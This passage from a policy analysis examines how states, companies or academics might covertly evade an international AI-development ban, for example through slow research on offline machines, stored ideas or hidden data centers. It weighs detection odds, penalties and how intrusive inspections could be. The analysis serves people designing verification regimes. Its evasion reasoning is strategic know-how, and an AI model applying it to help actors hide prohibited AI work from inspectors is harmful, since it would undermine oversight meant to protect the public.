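With the same numbers, the evader gains by cheating whenever the penalty is worth less than 2.25 years of progress, however long the agreement lasts. The second case is more realistic because inspectors can seize machines and notebooks, but the most valuable result may be a short description of what worked, which several people will remember. A designer therefore can't rely on accumulating risk to deter the evader, and the penalty has to outweigh the gain from each additional year.

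### What stored ideas are worth

An evader may not need to use its ideas during the agreement. It can keep them until the agreement ends or collapses, then apply them on clusters that nobody monitors anymore. A party that expects the agreement to fail may find this the most attractive feature of the slow route.

Such a store would contain many false leads, because small tests also pass ideas that don't help at scale. In the earlier illustration, only 16 of the 212 ideas that passed would help at scale. Finding those 16 would require larger tests after the agreement ended. If each test took 10^23 FLOP, 10,000 H100s could complete all 212 in about two months. The evader couldn't use the ideas immediately, but it would start with a short list while its rivals were still proposing candidates.

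How long this head start lasts depends on how fast everyone moves afterwards. If all parties resume at twice the normal pace, a lead equal to a year's progress at the normal pace will last six months. Some ideas will also remain more useful than others. Improved tools around a model may work immediately, but a training method that looked good only on tiny models may be worthless.

Rivals might also steal the stored ideas. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Choussat and Khoja expect that the secrets of any country racing ahead would leak to its rival, which would then catch up on algorithms. Their prediction concerns large companies, where staff move between jobs and discuss breakthroughs on the office chat system. It would be harder to steal from twenty people with offline laptops. But if a theft succeeded, the rival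 would have the same ideas and the evader would still bear the legal risk.

#### Smaller violations later

As algorithms improve, states will have to adjust what counts as AI hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide to verification from the institute behind the draft agreement. They can adjust only for improvements they know about. If an evader has secretly halved the computation a dangerous model requires, a limit based on public methods is twice as lenient as intended.

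This erosion is slow when research runs at a quarter of its normal pace. Frontier models in 2025 used roughly 10 to 100 times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a year of normal progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of three, as the draft assumes, fitting such a model under the limit would take two to four years at the normal pace. The evader would need 8 to 17 years, or 5 to 10 with Epoch AI's faster estimate of a factor of six.

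The evader could reach less ambitious targets sooner, but they would be of little use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24. After five or six years of slow research, the evader could train a model of similar ability within the limit, but anyone can already download those two models. The calculation also optimistically assumes that gains found on small machines carry over in full to a run of 10^24 FLOP. Erosion through slow research is therefore mainly a problem for agreements that last a decade or more, unless the evader also has a hidden cluster larger than the limits allow.

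### A hidden data center instead

Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge because they can run both the experiments and the AI systems that devise them. Once AI can do the research by itself, he writes, a violator needs only computing power and no longer needs human experts, who might talk.

The largest penalty at which cheating is worthwhile, measured in years of progress, is the evader's pace divided by its odds of detection in a year. A hidden data center that works at normal pace is four times as fast as the slow route in the example. The slow route can therefore be the better choice at some penalty only if its odds of detection are less than a quarter of the data center's. If the slow route has a 10% risk of detection each year, or odds of 1 to 9, the data center's risk has to be above 31%.

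Whether the risk is that high depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect facilities with 1,000 chips to be much harder to find than those with 10,000, and 1,000 chips is still more than 60 times the monitoring threshold. A state with this many untracked chips would probably use them. If chip tracking and intelligence work raised the annual risk to 50%, the data center would be worthwhile only if the penalty was below one year of progress, while the slow route would still be worthwhile for penalties of up to 2.25 years. Getting better at finding hidden data centers would therefore lead some evaders to use smaller machines.

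Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, an inefficient technique that the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then largely abandoned because it consumed so much labor and electricity. Still, by Cochran's account, the American plant at Oak Ridge used it to produce about 22 kg of highly enriched uranium in six weeks of 1945. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA had described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations, which concerned the sites and material that Iraq declared. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq hid the extent of its program from the United States until the war, and the war interrupted the work before Iraq had a bomb. Slowness evidently didn't deter a government that badly wanted the result and had trouble getting anything faster. But a first bomb would have transformed Iraq's position, and a year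 of AI progress may have no comparable effect.

### Who would choose the slow route?

The covert state project, one of Scher's three kinds of violator, would rely on small offline systems only if it could neither hide a data center nor buy chips through intermediaries. It might still use them as a supplement, since a few dozen researchers with workstations cost a government almost nothing and can preserve its expertise.

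Established developers could do well by obeying the law, because the agreement would let them keep selling access to existing models, and a conviction would put that business at risk. A developer that cheated might prefer to disguise experiments as permitted work on its own monitored cluster, where they would run faster. The slow route would be useful to it mainly for saving up ideas until the agreement ends. A few of its employees may be more tempted than the company, because they know which experiments they were about to run and have less revenue to lose.

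Rogue academics often have no other way to do the research. Their speed relative to others hardly matters, since they have no large cluster on which to turn a lead into a powerful model. Scher expects some might publish their findings. Publishing would make them easy to catch, but it would also give the findings to everyone, including better-equipped violators who took no risk to get them.

Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He bases this on general expectations about behavior. People and companies mostly obey laws, partly from fear of punishment, which here could include prison. The research would also carry a stigma, and investors would leave a field that exposed them to legal and financial risk. He says the figure depends on how credible the enforcement is, so it isn't evidence that enforcement would work.

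If progress were proportional to effort, all violators together would make between five weeks and one year of progress in ten years at 1–10%. They would probably make less, because secret groups can't share results and would repeat one another's experiments. But the reasons behind the estimate apply much better to companies and academics than to governments. A state doesn't imprison the staff of its own secret project, and it doesn't need outside investors. A single state might therefore account for most of the remaining effort, and the worldwide average would then be a poor guide to that state's speed.

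### How closely can inspectors watch people?

If the slow route is attractive because detection is unlikely, inspectors could watch people and their devices more closely. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control usually fails over monitoring. It has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of monitoring does both.

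Their model also shows what the loss of speed is worth to an agreement. Let λ be the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught and punished, and S is the most that the rival can offer in return for compliance. Leaving out the cost of the attempt and the discounting of future gains, their condition for a workable agreement is

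[ λ + τ × (1 − λ) ] × S ≥ λ × G

Suppose G is five times S. If the cheater has a 10% chance of success in each period, the rival must notice an attempt at least 44% of the time. If slowness reduces the chance of success to 2.5%, noticing 10% of attempts is enough. An agreement can therefore work with much weaker monitoring of slow evasion than of fast evasion. The model is too reassuring in one respect, because it assumes that everyone learns immediately when an attempt succeeds. A party that stores its ideas can succeed in secret and keep collecting the rewards for compliance.

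But even a 10% chance may require very intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect this for any activity that is small, quick, possible at many sites and similar to permitted work. They compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production needs large, distinctive plants, but people could make the weapons at many military bases and pass the work off as tests of conventional explosives, which makes the second ban harder to monitor safely. Large training runs are like producing the material, while research on a laptop is like turning it into weapons.

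They also emphasize the other secrets that lie near what inspectors want to see. A rack of AI chips holds some company secrets, but a military researcher's phone may hold the names of colleagues, travel plans, medical details and messages about unrelated weapons, all of which would help a foreign intelligence service recruit or blackmail the researcher. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that new technology doesn't always make arms control easier, since tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from data it hands over today.

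Inspectors could infer little from a state's refusal to let foreigners search its officers' laptops, because the state might be hiding AI research or might have ordinary reasons to refuse. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after it had given up its weapons programs, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow its government.

Choussat and Khoja think this problem is smaller for AI than for weapons. They argue that states can already steal trade secrets from AI companies fairly easily, so letting foreign inspectors in would give away little that is still secret. That is plausible for work devices in a commercial laboratory, but the argument doesn't extend to defense ministry staff or to what people keep on their personal phones.

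As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", a design that lets the inspected party check that the monitoring reveals only whether that party is complying. For example, a program on a researcher's work computer might report only that it had found no forbidden training code. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for large computing clusters against a hostile state. Personal devices would be harder still, because the owner can leave the monitored phone at home and use another.

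Governments will therefore have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. One worry at the time was that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible but difficult, and opponents of a complete ban used the most favorable assumptions about the method to argue that no ban could be verified. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal. Opponents of limits on AI could use research on laptops in the same way, whether or not any government would find such research worth doing.
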